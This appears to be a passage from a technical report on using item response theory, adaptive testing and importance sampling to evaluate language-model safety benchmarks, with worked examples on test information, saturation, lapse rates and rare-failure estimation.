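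Such errors make a test look more precise than it is. An item's information, the usual measure of its usefulness, grows with the square of its discrimination. If an item's true discrimination is 68% of the estimated value, its true information at an ability level equal to its difficulty is less than half the estimated value.

### How much an answer reveals

Write x for the result of one item, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of that result is

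x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)

Under the 2PL, the slope of P with respect to θ is aP(1 − P), and the slope of the log-likelihood simplifies to a(x − P). This is how hard the answer pulls the ability estimate up or down. An expected answer barely moves the estimate, while a surprising one moves it a lot. Fisher information is the variance of this pull. Because a pass-or-fail result has variance P(1 − P), the item's information is

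I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information peaks at a²/4, where a is the item's discrimination, when the test-taker has an even chance of passing. It falls towards zero as the result becomes nearly certain. If the answers are independent given ability, the information from the items adds up to the test information, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the test information. This treats the item properties as known, but in practice they are estimates too, as Dexterities' *test and item information functions in dexter* (2018) notes, so the true uncertainty is larger.

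Consider a test of 100 identical items with a = 1.5:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of passing each item | Expected failures | Test information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 56 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 82% | 18 | 34 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 95% | 4.7 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 99.75% | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.3 |

The test works very well for a model at the items' difficulty and hardly at all for one four units above. There the standard error is wider than the whole standard deviation of a typical reference group, and 78% of the time the model will get a perfect score. (With so few failures expected, the standard error is itself only a rough guide.)

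Near the ceiling, P is almost 1, so the information is roughly a² times the expected number of failures. The expected number of failures therefore limits the precision of a saturated test, however many items the test contains.

### Easy items and harder ones

Doubling the test to 200 of the same items would lower the standard error four units up from 1.3 to 0.95. Lowering it to 0.13 would take about 10,000 items. Ten items with the same discrimination but a difficulty equal to the model's ability would carry as much information as about 1,000 of the easy ones. Lord (1952), in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*, found that a test whose items vary in difficulty discriminates less well at any one ability level than a test of equally discriminating items that all suit that level. But a test built for one level measures the others poorly. Adaptive testing avoids this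 by choosing items to fit each test-taker.

High discrimination is a disadvantage when a model's ability is far from an item's difficulty. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) states that under the 2PL, an item's information, summed over the whole ability scale, equals its discrimination a. A more discriminating item therefore provides more information in total, but over a narrower range of ability. When ability equals difficulty, an item with a = 1.5 provides nine times as much information as one with a = 0.5. When ability is four units above difficulty, the item with a = 0.5 provides nearly five times as much as the other. A set of items that clearly separated last year's models may therefore be almost useless for separating this year's.

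Graded scoring could add information without adding items. If a judge sorts responses into L clearly separate levels of severity, an item can provide up to L − 1 times as much total information as it would with two levels. *CalibratedRubric* proposes graded scoring for future evaluations but doesn't test it.

### Perfect records

If a model passes every item, IRT without a prior gives no finite estimate of its ability. Each pass is more probable at a higher θ, so the likelihood of a perfect record rises with θ and has no maximum. *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* illustrates this with a two-item test. A single failure makes the estimate finite. On the 100-item test, one failure puts the most likely ability at 3.06 units above the items' difficulty, and two failures put it at 2.59. If the one failure was a false alarm by the judge, that error alone lowered the estimate from infinity to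 about 3.

With a prior, even a perfect record gives a finite ability estimate, but the prior largely determines it. Suppose the 100 items all have a difficulty of 0. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, passing all of them gives an estimate of 2.67. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the estimate to 3.44, whereas keeping the original prior and adding another 100 passes raises it only to 3.05.

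The prior also shrinks the reported standard error. Spagliardi and colleagues estimate ability at the peak of the combined evidence from prior and answers, and calculate the standard error as

1 / √(1/σ² + test information)

where σ is the prior's standard deviation. For a model four units above the items, with σ = 1, this gives 0.80 instead of 1.3. The answers contribute 0.55 to the sum and the prior contributes 1, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent precision comes from the assumption.

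An item that every model passes likewise has no best-fitting finite difficulty, and it provides no information about how the models differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before fitting. Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items whose results had almost no variance. With their 29 to 82 models per benchmark, these were the items on which all the models got the same result.

Dropping these items is reasonable for ranking models but risky for estimating how often they fail. Suppose 192 models each answer a prompt once, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of responding unsafely. There is about an 83% chance that they all pass, in which case the evaluator will discard the prompt as uninformative. The information formula also has no term for harm. A rare failure on a discarded prompt could matter more than frequent failures on the remaining prompts, for example if it gave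 someone working instructions for a weapon.

### One trait

The 2PL assumes that a single ability accounts for performance on all items. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that this assumption may suit language models better than people, because the models all first learn to predict internet text and that shared objective may dominate their performance. The argument is plausible for tests of knowledge but weaker for tests of behaviour, since developers teach refusal after that stage and differ on which requests a model should refuse.

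The evidence suggests that safety tests do not measure a single trait. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on eight safety benchmarks, a single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that a model may resist direct harmful requests but be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A single score for such a model would depend on how many items of each kind the test included.

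Even questions from a single school subject can lack a clear common trait. In Takayama and Shimizu's fit for high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had a discrimination of zero, which means models with higher estimated ability were no more likely to answer them correctly.

### Independent answers

The information from each item can be added up only if the answers are independent once ability is taken into account. Language models usually start each item with no memory of the others, but their answers can still be dependent, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains. A model that falls for one trick will probably fall for it again in a similar prompt, whatever its general tendency to answer safely. With a leftover correlation of only 0.1 in families of 25 prompts, the true standard error would be about 1.8 times the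 calculated one.

Calibration also assumes that test-takers answer independently, which is hard to defend for language models. Of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, 100 came from five developers, including 36 from Alibaba and 19 from Mistral. Some were dated releases of the same model, and two entries under different names appeared to be the same model. The effective number of test-takers is therefore well below 192, and the usual formulas understate the uncertainty in the item estimates. Random splits don't expose this problem because related models end up in both halves, so holding out whole model families would be a stricter test.

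### Stable items

Item response theory requires an item to have the same difficulty and discrimination for every test-taker, and to keep them over time. A model that has trained on a question is more likely to answer it correctly than its ability would predict, and a prompt can become easier for all models once developers train against it. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their item properties depend on the group of models they tested and aren't intrinsic to the prompts. This matters most for a new frontier model, whose ability may be well beyond the range in the calibrating group.

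The testing procedure can also affect ability estimates. Takayama and Shimizu compared estimates for 22 models on two public leaderboards that used the same MMLU questions but different prompts and scoring. One leaderboard recorded whether each model chose the right answer, and the other recorded the probability it gave to that answer. The first tended to produce higher estimates, largely because a model gets full credit for choosing the right answer even when it gives that answer a probability well below 1.

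The idea of a fixed item is doubtful for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. The difficulty of a later step can depend on what the agent did earlier, as the Stanford chapter points out. The agent's success also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its attempts. An "ability" estimated from such tasks partly measures the scaffold, so a developer could raise it without changing the model.

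## How adaptive testing chooses the next question

Items are most informative when their difficulty matches the model's ability, but evaluators don't know a new model's ability before testing it. Adaptive testing therefore re-estimates ability after every answer and uses the new estimate to choose the next item. The method comes from educational testing. Spagliardi and colleagues, who adapted it to safety benchmarks, credit it to a 1984 article by Weiss and Kingsbury, and Lord developed most of the theory behind it.

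### The procedure

1. Calibrate a pool of items on the answers of earlier models.
2. Give the new model a starting estimate, usually 0, the average of the calibrating group.
3. Find the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
4. Put that item to the model and score the response.
5. Re-estimate the model's ability from all its answers so far.
6. Stop if the estimate is precise enough or the item budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 3.

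Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built the item pools in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* using the answers of more than 3,000 models to five capability benchmarks. They removed items that over 95% of the models got right. On a behaviour test, that filter would remove a prompt that draws an unsafe response from one model in thirty.

The starting estimate matters less, because a few answers outweigh it. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) gives every model the same ten questions before adaptive selection begins. A developer testing a new version of an existing model could start from the old version's estimated ability and skip a few questions.

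For step 5, Spagliardi and colleagues use their bell-curve prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and find the most probable ability by repeating this update until it settles:

new θ = θ + [−θ + Σ a(x − P)] / [1 + Σ a²P(1 − P)]

Both sums run over the items answered so far, with x = 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P calculated at the current θ. The standard error is one over the square root of the denominator. Suppose a model passes its first item, which has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0. The numerator is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the denominator is 1 + 0.5625 = 1.5625, so the estimate moves from 0 to 0.48. Repeating the update brings it to 0.49.

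### Two runs through the same pool

This example uses a pool of 31 items with difficulties from −2.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, all with a discrimination of 1.5. Because the discriminations are equal, the most informative unused item is always the one whose difficulty is nearest to the current ability estimate. Model A has a true ability of 0.5, well within the pool's range. Model B has a true ability of 4, three units above the hardest item. Standard errors are in brackets.

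| Answer | Model A: item difficulty and result | Model A: estimate | Model B: item difficulty and result | Model B: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0, pass | 0.49 (0.82) | 0.0, pass | 0.49 (0.82) |
| 2 | 0.5, fail | 0.13 (0.69) | 0.5, pass | 0.87 (0.73) |
| 3 | 0.1, pass | 0.41 (0.62) | 0.9, pass | 1.19 (0.67) |
| 4 | 0.4, fail | 0.17 (0.56) | 1.0, pass | 1.43 (0.63) |
| 5 | 0.2, pass | 0.38 (0.52) | 0.8, pass | 1.58 (0.60) |
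| 6 | 0.3, pass | 0.54 (0.49) | 0.7, pass | 1.68 (0.58) |

Model A's estimate moves above and below its true value while the standard error shrinks. Model B answers the hardest item fourth, and after that the evaluator can only give it easier ones.

Model B's standard error is almost as small as model A's, but B's true ability is four standard errors above its estimate. The formula calculates information at the estimated ability, where a pass is still somewhat uncertain, and it counts the prior as evidence. At B's true ability, all these passes were nearly certain, so they gave little information.

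Giving Model B the rest of the pool wouldn't help much. It has about a 92% chance of passing all 31 items, which would give an ability estimate of 2.03 with a standard error of 0.52. Model A reached that precision with its fifth answer. At an ability of 4, the whole pool provides about 0.18 units of information, while a single new item of difficulty 4 would provide 0.56, about three times as much. Adaptive selection can only choose from the items in the pool, so someone has to write harder ones first.

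Real pools have the same limit. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) point out that items no calibrating model answered correctly all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model quickly reaches those items, and the calibration gives no way to tell which of them are harder. They recommend refitting the item properties regularly with answers from newer models. Li and colleagues measured the effect of not refitting by calibrating a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and testing it on later ones. Depending on the stopping rule, the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.08–0.12 to 0.13–0.16. That is tolerable, but the later models were not necessarily beyond the pool's range.

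### Other ways to choose an item

Picking the item with maximum information relies on the current ability estimate, which may be far off after two or three answers. The rule also tends to select items with the highest estimated discrimination. These items are the worst choice if the ability estimate is far off, and their discrimination estimates are the most likely to be wrong because of calibration errors.

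One alternative is to choose the item with the lowest expected posterior variance. For each unused item, the evaluator calculates how uncertain the ability estimate would be after a pass and after a failure, then averages the two, weighted by how likely each result is. This method accounts for every ability level that is still plausible instead of only the most probable one.

Another alternative uses Kullback-Leibler information, which measures how well an item would distinguish the current estimate from some other ability. If the chance of a pass is P at the current estimate and Q at the other ability, it equals

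P ln(P/Q) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

The evaluator averages this quantity over a range of abilities around the estimate and narrows the range as answers come in. Early on, the rule favours items that are useful over a wide range. Later, it picks nearly the same items as the maximum-information rule, because Fisher information describes how fast the quantity grows near the estimate.

On a safety test, these rules would help most when the judge makes an early mistake, though neither would have helped with model B. If the judge wrongly flags a safe model's first response, maximum information selects easier prompts, and the evaluator wastes some items before the estimate recovers. The extra computation is trivial next to an agent task that takes hours.

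The choice of rule may not matter much in practice. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) simulated adaptive tests on 40 language models, varying how the first item was picked, how the ability estimate was updated and which of five rules picked later items. These settings made little difference on most of the six benchmarks, but on MMLU the typical error in the ability estimate ranged from 0.14 to 0.98 depending on the settings. The study left out some of the slower rules and did not test the two rules described earlier.

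### Covering every kind of harm

Exam boards consider content as well as information when choosing which questions a student sees. A mathematics test has to include some geometry even if the algebra questions discriminate better. Li and colleagues argue that shortened benchmarks need the same content balancing, or they may overemphasise narrow skills. The algorithm they tested doesn't balance content, although they say it could.

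A safety test without content balance could skip a whole category of harm. Suppose the prompts about self-harm have a discrimination of 0.75 and all the others have 1.5. Even a matched self-harm prompt then provides only a quarter as much information as a matched prompt from another category. The evaluator would not use a self-harm prompt until every remaining prompt in the other categories was at least 1.76 units away from the estimate. The model could then get a safety estimate with a small standard error without being tested on self-harm at all. Since safety benchmarks don't measure a single trait, good behaviour in other categories is weak evidence about the missing one.

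Any short test can leave out an entire hazard. If an evaluator drew 30 of the 264 prompts in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark at random, the test would have no prompts for at least one of the eleven hazards about 44% of the time.

The simplest remedy is a quota, where the evaluator first picks the category furthest behind its share, then the most informative item within it. This makes the overall estimate somewhat less precise. It also doesn't give a useful result for each hazard, because 30 items spread over eleven hazards average fewer than three per hazard. A developer that wants to make a claim about each hazard needs a separate test for each, with its own stopping rule. To catch severe but rare failures, an evaluator could also set aside some prompts that every model must answer, regardless of how well those prompts distinguish between models.

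### Limiting how often an item appears

Human test-takers remember questions and pass them on, so exam boards limit how often each question appears. Li and colleagues adopted one method for this, picking at random from the five most informative items instead of always using the most informative one. In their tests, item exposure stayed below 12% and the overlap between two models' tests was 11% to 23%.

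During a test, a language model doesn't remember an earlier item unless it is in the same context window, so Kipnis and colleagues consider exposure less of a problem for language models. But developers can train models on exposed items. Kipnis and colleagues showed the effect by training three small Llama models on one version of their benchmark. The models' scores rose by 6 to 8 points on that version but by no more than about 3 on a second version with different items. A developer that trained on exposed safety prompts could likewise raise its model's score with little improvement on other prompts.

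Low average exposure also doesn't guarantee low exposure for the items given to frontier models. Li and colleagues' models varied widely in ability, so the tests drew on different parts of the pool. The leading models at any given time have similar abilities, so an adaptive test would give them all the same few hard items, which are the most expensive to replace.

### When to stop

A test can stop after a fixed number of items or once the estimate reaches a chosen precision. Under the second rule, each model gets as many items as that precision requires. Hofmann and colleagues followed one model, OLMo1-7B, through its training and stopped each test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The tests took around 20 items early in training and over 80 midway through.

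Li and colleagues also end a test once its estimate is precise enough, but they require at least 30 items and allow at most 500. On two of their benchmarks, tests averaged 30 items under both of the looser precision targets, so the minimum usually determined when they stopped.

A precision rule can stop a test too early or too late. Kipnis and colleagues stopped their simulated tests at a standard error of 0.1 or when the pool ran out. Many tests used either a small number of items or the entire pool, and some of the short ones settled on a wrong ability estimate. The item model also had a large effect on test length. The median test on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, took 27 items under the three-parameter model and 1,189 under the four-parameter model, which allows for slips. Safety evaluators who want to allow for slips may therefore lose much of the saving in items.

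If a safety test runs out of questions before reaching the target, the evaluator should report that the model is out of range. An estimate like model B's 2.03 would mislead readers even with a standard error.

A test meant only to rank models can stop once their order is clear. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) tests close competitors for longer and stops early on models that are far apart. This used 32% fewer items than adaptive tests of fixed length. The method suits comparing the safety of several models, but not a company's decision about whether to release a single model, because that decision doesn't involve a ranking.

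### Short fixed tests

An evaluator can also use item properties to choose one short test and give it to every model. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) did this in *tinyBenchmarks*. They used the answers of 395 models to group similar items, kept the most typical item from each group and weighted it by the size of its group. They then used IRT to predict the answers to the omitted items. With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, they estimated a model's full score to within about two percentage points on average. A preliminary adaptive version was more accurate but took over five minutes to run.

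Kipnis and colleagues worked with more than 5,000 models. They divided the ability scale into bands and kept the most informative item in each band, which reduced six benchmarks from 28,632 items to 858. The short version reproduced the individual benchmark scores with a typical error of 1.24 points and the overall average with an error of 0.58 points.

In a fixed test, every model answers the same prompts, so readers can compare two models failure by failure. Adaptive tests don't allow this, and their raw pass rates mean little. A model within the pool's range passes about half of its items however able it is, because the evaluator keeps choosing items that the model has an even chance of passing. Publishing this pass rate for a behaviour test would alarm people for no reason. However, a fixed test is easier to memorise, and the whole test can saturate at once.

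Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive tests when accuracy matters most and fixed tests when simplicity and comparability matter more. One of their fixed tests takes items in turn from four bands of difficulty. This keeps some hard items in the test but doesn't balance the kinds of harm the items cover.

### What adaptive tests added

In Fluid Benchmarking, Hofmann and colleagues used adaptive selection to evaluate language models during training. They calibrated six capability benchmarks on 102 models, then tracked six other models as they trained. They also measured the effect of IRT separately from the effect of choosing items adaptively. In this table, rank error is how far a model's predicted rank on a related benchmark was from its true rank, and fluctuation is how much scores varied between successive training checkpoints. Lower values are better for both.

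| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, adaptive selection hardly improved the ranking, but it halved the fluctuation. It also avoided faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. Random 100-item tests contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled MMLU questions, compared with 0.01 for adaptive ones.

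Fluid Benchmarking also delayed saturation. Late in OLMo2-7B's training, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag stopped rising clearly, but its estimated ability kept improving. This worked because HellaSwag still had items hard enough for the model. Many safety tests in release documents may have no such items left for the newest models.

Others have since extended the method. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to medical benchmarks. Spagliardi et al. and Fonseca Rivera et al. have used it to shorten safety benchmarks.

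Li and colleagues report needing up to 90% fewer items than a full benchmark, but a short random test is a tougher comparison. When they converted abilities back into ordinary scores, their adaptive test of HellaSwag had an average error of 2.0 percentage points with 41 items, against 2.4 points for 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the errors were 2.3 points with 48 adaptive items and 2.1 points with 100 random ones. Adaptive selection needed roughly half as many items for similar accuracy. An error of two points is acceptable when scores are spread widely, but it is more than twice the gap between a model that is safe 99% of the time and one that is safe 99.9%.

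## Why an ability estimate is not a failure rate

An adaptive test can rank models with a few dozen items each, but a company about to release a model also needs to know how often it will fail in use. A precise ability estimate doesn't give that rate, because its precision comes from prompts the model fails about half the time, and tail failures happen on prompts the model nearly always handles safely.

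The failure rate p is an average over everything that users send:

p = Σ D(x) f(x)

Here D(x) is input x's share of real use, and f(x) is the chance that the model responds unsafely to x. An item's information, a²P(1 − P), does not depend on how often the prompt occurs, so a prompt that one user in a billion sends can be far more informative than one that millions send every day.

The share of items failed in an adaptive test is no substitute for a failure rate, because the way items are chosen keeps it near half. *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT) Overview* (2012) reports that candidates in the US licensing exam for nurses get about half the items wrong whether they pass or fail. The exam usually ends when there is 95% certainty that the candidate's ability is above or below the passing standard, according to NCSBN (2011), the council of nursing boards that runs it. That is enough to decide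 who gets a licence, but not to estimate how many mistakes a new nurse will make per thousand patients.

### Two models with the same ability

Suppose two models have the same ability, and every item has a discrimination of 1.5. One, the steady model, follows the two-parameter curve exactly. The other, the lapsing model, follows the same curve but also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at random on any prompt, however easy. Both take an adaptive test of 50 items, with about a 50% chance of passing each one, and are then deployed on prompts whose difficulty is eight units below their ability.

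| | Steady model | Lapsing model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing a half-way item | 50% | 50.05% |
| Expected failures on 50 such items | 25 | 25.025 |
| Failures per million on easy traffic | about 6 | about 1,006 |

The lapses add only 0.025 expected failures to the test, because half of them occur on items the model would have failed anyway. But in use, the lapsing model fails more than 160 times as often as the steady one.

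An evaluator using only half-way items would need nearly 8 million of them for an 80% chance of noticing the extra failures, and even then couldn't distinguish them from the effect of an ability just 0.0013 units lower. But 3,000 prompts from the easy traffic would give a 95% chance of seeing the lapsing model fail at least once, and less than a 2% chance of seeing the steady model fail.

An easy prompt provides about 1,000 times as much Fisher information about the lapse rate as a half-way item does, but only about 1/40,000 as much about ability. An adaptive test that selects items for ability will therefore avoid the prompts that would reveal lapses.

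Vision scientists have run into this problem too. They show an observer stimuli of varying strength and plot how often the observer detects them. Observers sometimes miss even obvious stimuli, and the share they miss is the lapse rate. Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, recounts an earlier finding that ignoring lapses can badly bias estimates of the curve's position and slope. The proposed remedy was to estimate the lapse rate along with the rest of the curve. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins reports trying to replicate the remedy's success and finding that the biases remained. They were especially large when an adaptive method had chosen the stimuli.

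According to the website of the Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting these curves, the data contain "virtually no information about the lapse rate" if few or no trials come from the range where performance is near its ceiling. Vision scientists usually consider the lapse rate a nuisance and trials spent on measuring it a waste, so Prins developed an adaptive method that tests near the ceiling only when this helps to locate the rest of the curve. For a safety evaluator who wants a failure rate, measuring the lapse rate is the priority.

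The four-parameter model allows for slips, but it doesn't solve the problem either. *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) gives the standard form, in which each item has a ceiling that is the same for every test-taker, so the steady and lapsing models would have the same predicted failure rate on every prompt. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need a separate lapse rate for each model, plus enough easy prompts to estimate it.

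### Reading a rate off the curve

An evaluator could still estimate ability from the 50 items, follow the curve eight units down and read off a failure rate. The standard error of the ability estimate would be about 0.19, which gives a 95% range of roughly 3.5 to 11 failures per million. Both models would get this range, although the lapsing model's true rate is about 1,006 per million.

That range covers only the uncertainty in ability. If the items' true discrimination were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the steady model would fail 68 times per million uses instead of 6. If it were 1.8, the model would fail about 0.5 times per million. A 20% error in discrimination changes the predicted rate by a factor of eleven, and errors of that size are common when the items are calibrated on few models.

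The choice of curve matters even more. With suitable scaling, IRT's two standard curves, the logistic and the cumulative normal, never differ by more than about one percentage point, so evaluators can rarely distinguish them from test data. But eight units above the items' difficulty, the logistic curve predicts 6 failures in a million and the normal curve predicts about one in a trillion, and the evaluator has no reason from the test data to prefer either figure.

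The usual checks of fit are much too coarse to help. On six safety benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues compared each item's predicted share of safe responses with the observed share and found a typical error of up to four percentage points. An error of four points is small enough for ranking models, but it is 40 times the lapse rate in the example.

### When item response theory can predict a rate

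Educational testers do use IRT to predict average scores, with good results. *IRT Estimation of Domain Scores* (Bock, 1997) compares two ways to estimate the share of a large set of calibrated items that a student would answer correctly. The first is to use the percentage correct on a random sample of the items. The second is to estimate the student's ability, use each item's curve to predict the chance of a correct answer, and average those chances over the full set. The second method doesn't require the test items to be a random sample, and on real data it predicted the score on the full set more accurately.

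A safety evaluator could do the same with a stated mix of inputs:

predicted failure rate = Σ D(x) [1 − P(x)]

where P(x) is the chance of a safe response to input x at the model's estimated ability. Suppose a third of the inputs are at the model's half-way point, a third are one unit easier and a third are two units easier. The predicted failure rate is 24%. Random lapses once in 1,000 answers would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, and switching to the normal curve would change the result by less than one point. None of the earlier problems matters much here.

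The method can even work for fairly rare failures. Suppose 0.1% of traffic is one unit below the model's ability and the rest is eight units below. The steady model then fails about 189 times per million uses, and 97% of those failures come from the harder 0.1%. An adaptive test of 50 well-matched items would estimate this rate with a relative error of about 23%. An evaluator sampling traffic at random would need about 100,000 trials to do as well. The adaptive test needs fewer because the answers to hard prompts inform the predictions for all the others.

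However, the evaluator has to know that the harder prompts make up 0.1% of traffic. If they really make up 1%, the failure rate is nearly ten times higher. Estimating that share means assigning difficulties to real prompts that no calibrating model has answered. (When attackers choose the inputs, there may be no stable share to estimate.)

The evaluator also has to assume that the curve holds for the easy 99.9% of traffic. The lapsing model would fail nearly 1,200 times per million on this mix, about six times the prediction. To check for lapses, the evaluator has to test easy prompts. Ruling out a lapse rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Ruling out an overall failure rate that low takes the same number, so an evaluator who can run that many trials hardly needs the curve.

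Pooling the checks across models would require fewer prompts per model, but the pooled answers would limit only the group's average lapse rate. If 100 models each answered 3,000 easy prompts safely, the evaluator would have 300,000 clean answers. But if one model had a lapse rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other 99 never lapsed, the average would be only 1 in 100,000. A new model might have the higher rate.

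IRT can predict a failure rate if most failures come from prompts whose frequency is known and on which the evaluator has tested the item response curve. That condition usually doesn't hold for tail failures.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Evaluators can estimate the failure rate itself by choosing test inputs with importance sampling. They test inputs that they suspect may cause failures more often than those inputs occur in real use, then weight each result to correct for this. Analysts in finance, insurance and engineering already use importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare disasters.

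Let Q(x) be the share of the test that consists of input x. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

p = Σ D(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [D(x) / Q(x)] × f(x)

The last expression is an average over inputs drawn from Q. The evaluator can therefore draw n inputs from Q, record C = 1 for an unsafe response and C = 0 for a safe one, and calculate

estimated p = (1/n) Σ w C, where w = D(x) / Q(x)

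If an input is 50 times as common in the test as in real use, each failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. For any given input x, C averages f(x), so each term in the sum averages p and the estimate is unbiased. This holds for any Q that gives some chance to every input that occurs in real use and can cause a failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used this estimator to test simulated cars and walking robots, and Kim and colleagues used it on language models answering mathematics questions.

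The choice of Q affects how precise the estimate is. The variance of a single trial is

Σ D(x)² f(x) / Q(x) − p²

and it is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to D(x)√f(x), as Uesato and colleagues show. If two prompts are equally common and one fails 4% of the time and the other 1%, the first should appear twice as often in the test, not four times. Kim and colleagues give the ideal as D(x)f(x), without the square root. The two rules agree when every input either always fails or never does. In that case, every trial from the ideal Q would be a failure with a weight of exactly p, and one trial would give the right answer. Of course, nobody can build that test without already knowing which inputs fail and how common they are.

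In practice, the evaluator has to guess f(x). *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that learning where failures occur takes many examples of failure, which are scarce by definition. Uesato and colleagues instead learned from earlier, less reliable versions of the same system, but they caution that this isn't enough if the final version fails in entirely different ways.

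IRT could supply a guess too, since its curves predict which prompts a model is likely to fail. Uesato and colleagues point out that a poor guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the guess stays well away from zero. The logistic curve gets too close to zero on easy prompts. An evaluator following it would sample prompts eight units below the model's ability 285 times less often, relative to how common they are, than prompts at the curve's half-way point, and would miss almost all random lapses on them. The usual safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the test from ordinary traffic, which also limits how large any weight can get.

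Suppose an evaluator suspects a group of prompts that makes up 1% of traffic. The model fails on 5% of these prompts and almost never on the rest, so the true failure rate is about 0.05%. The evaluator draws half of a 1,000-item test from the suspicious group and half from all traffic. The group then makes up about 50.5% of the test, so the evaluator weights each failure in it by 0.01 / 0.505, or about 0.02. The evaluator can expect about 25 failures, which give an estimate of about 0.05% with a relative error of about 20%. Sampling only from all traffic would take about 52,000 trials to reach the same precision, and 1,000 trials would most likely produce no failures.

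Drawing the whole test from the suspicious group would have cut the relative error to 14%, but half of the test came from outside that group in case there were failures there too.

### A second failing region

That insurance is weaker than it looks. Suppose another 0.1% of traffic consists of prompts the evaluator never suspected, perhaps in an unusual language, and the model fails on all of them. The true failure rate is now 0.15%. In the same 1,000-item test, the expected number of failures from this second group is only 0.5. There is a 61% chance of seeing none, in which case the test will typically give an estimate of 0.05% with a relative error of 20%, as it would if the second group didn't exist.

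If one of these failures turns up, it has a weight of 2, about 100 times that of a failure in the suspected group. That single failure raises the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, to about 0.25%. The estimate is still unbiased, because the occasional large overestimates balance the more common underestimates. But its true relative error is 94%, while most evaluators who ran the test would see an error of 20%.

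Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that explain this result. One part shrinks as failures become more common in the test, and the other grows as the weights of the failures become more unequal. With only the suspected group, all failures have the same weight, so the second part is zero and the relative error is roughly one over the square root of 25. With both groups, the second part accounts for about 96% of the variance, but the evaluator can see it only after finding a failure in the second group. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights of observed failures can't show that the test has covered the unobserved ones.

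Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that the error in a failure-rate estimate can stay hidden even when the estimator is formally unbiased. In their example, a single measurement follows a standard bell curve, and the system fails if the measurement is too high or too low. If the limits were 4 and −3, the true failure rate would be about 1,380 per million. An evaluator who knew only about the upper limit might sample from a bell curve centred on 4. The estimate would then settle at about 32 per million with a small apparent error, although the true rate is 44 times as high. Failures at the low end would have an average weight of about a billion, but they would turn up only about once in 800 billion draws, too rarely for any real test to include one.

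Arief and colleagues propose training a classifier to draw a boundary wide enough to enclose all the failures, then estimating the probability that an input falls inside it. If the classifier is poor, the estimate is too high rather than too low. This guarantee requires the inputs to have an order, so that any situation more extreme than a failing one also fails. That may be reasonable for a car that follows another too closely, but prompts have no such order. A slightly ruder or longer request isn't always more likely to get an unsafe response.

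For language models, reporting the two halves of the test separately is a simpler precaution. If the 500 prompts from all traffic produce no failures outside the suspected group, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the failure rate from unsuspected causes, twelve times the estimate for the suspected group. Importance sampling measures the known problem precisely, but that bound still depends on how many ordinary prompts the evaluator has tried.

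For the same reason, sampling inputs selectively doesn't help with the lapsing model. Its lapses are equally likely on every prompt, so easy traffic contains no group to oversample, and a plain random sample is the ideal test. Measuring its failure rate with a relative error of 20% takes about 25,000 trials. Kim and colleagues note that their method may do little better than uniform sampling when errors are diffuse.

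An evaluator can, however, apply importance sampling to the responses instead of the prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and sample responses from a deliberately less safe version of the model. They weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version. This can reveal random lapses that no choice of prompts would make more frequent, but the evaluator needs access to both probabilities. It also gives the failure rate for only one prompt, so estimating the overall rate still requires a representative sample of prompts.

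## Item response models fitted to answers on safety benchmarks

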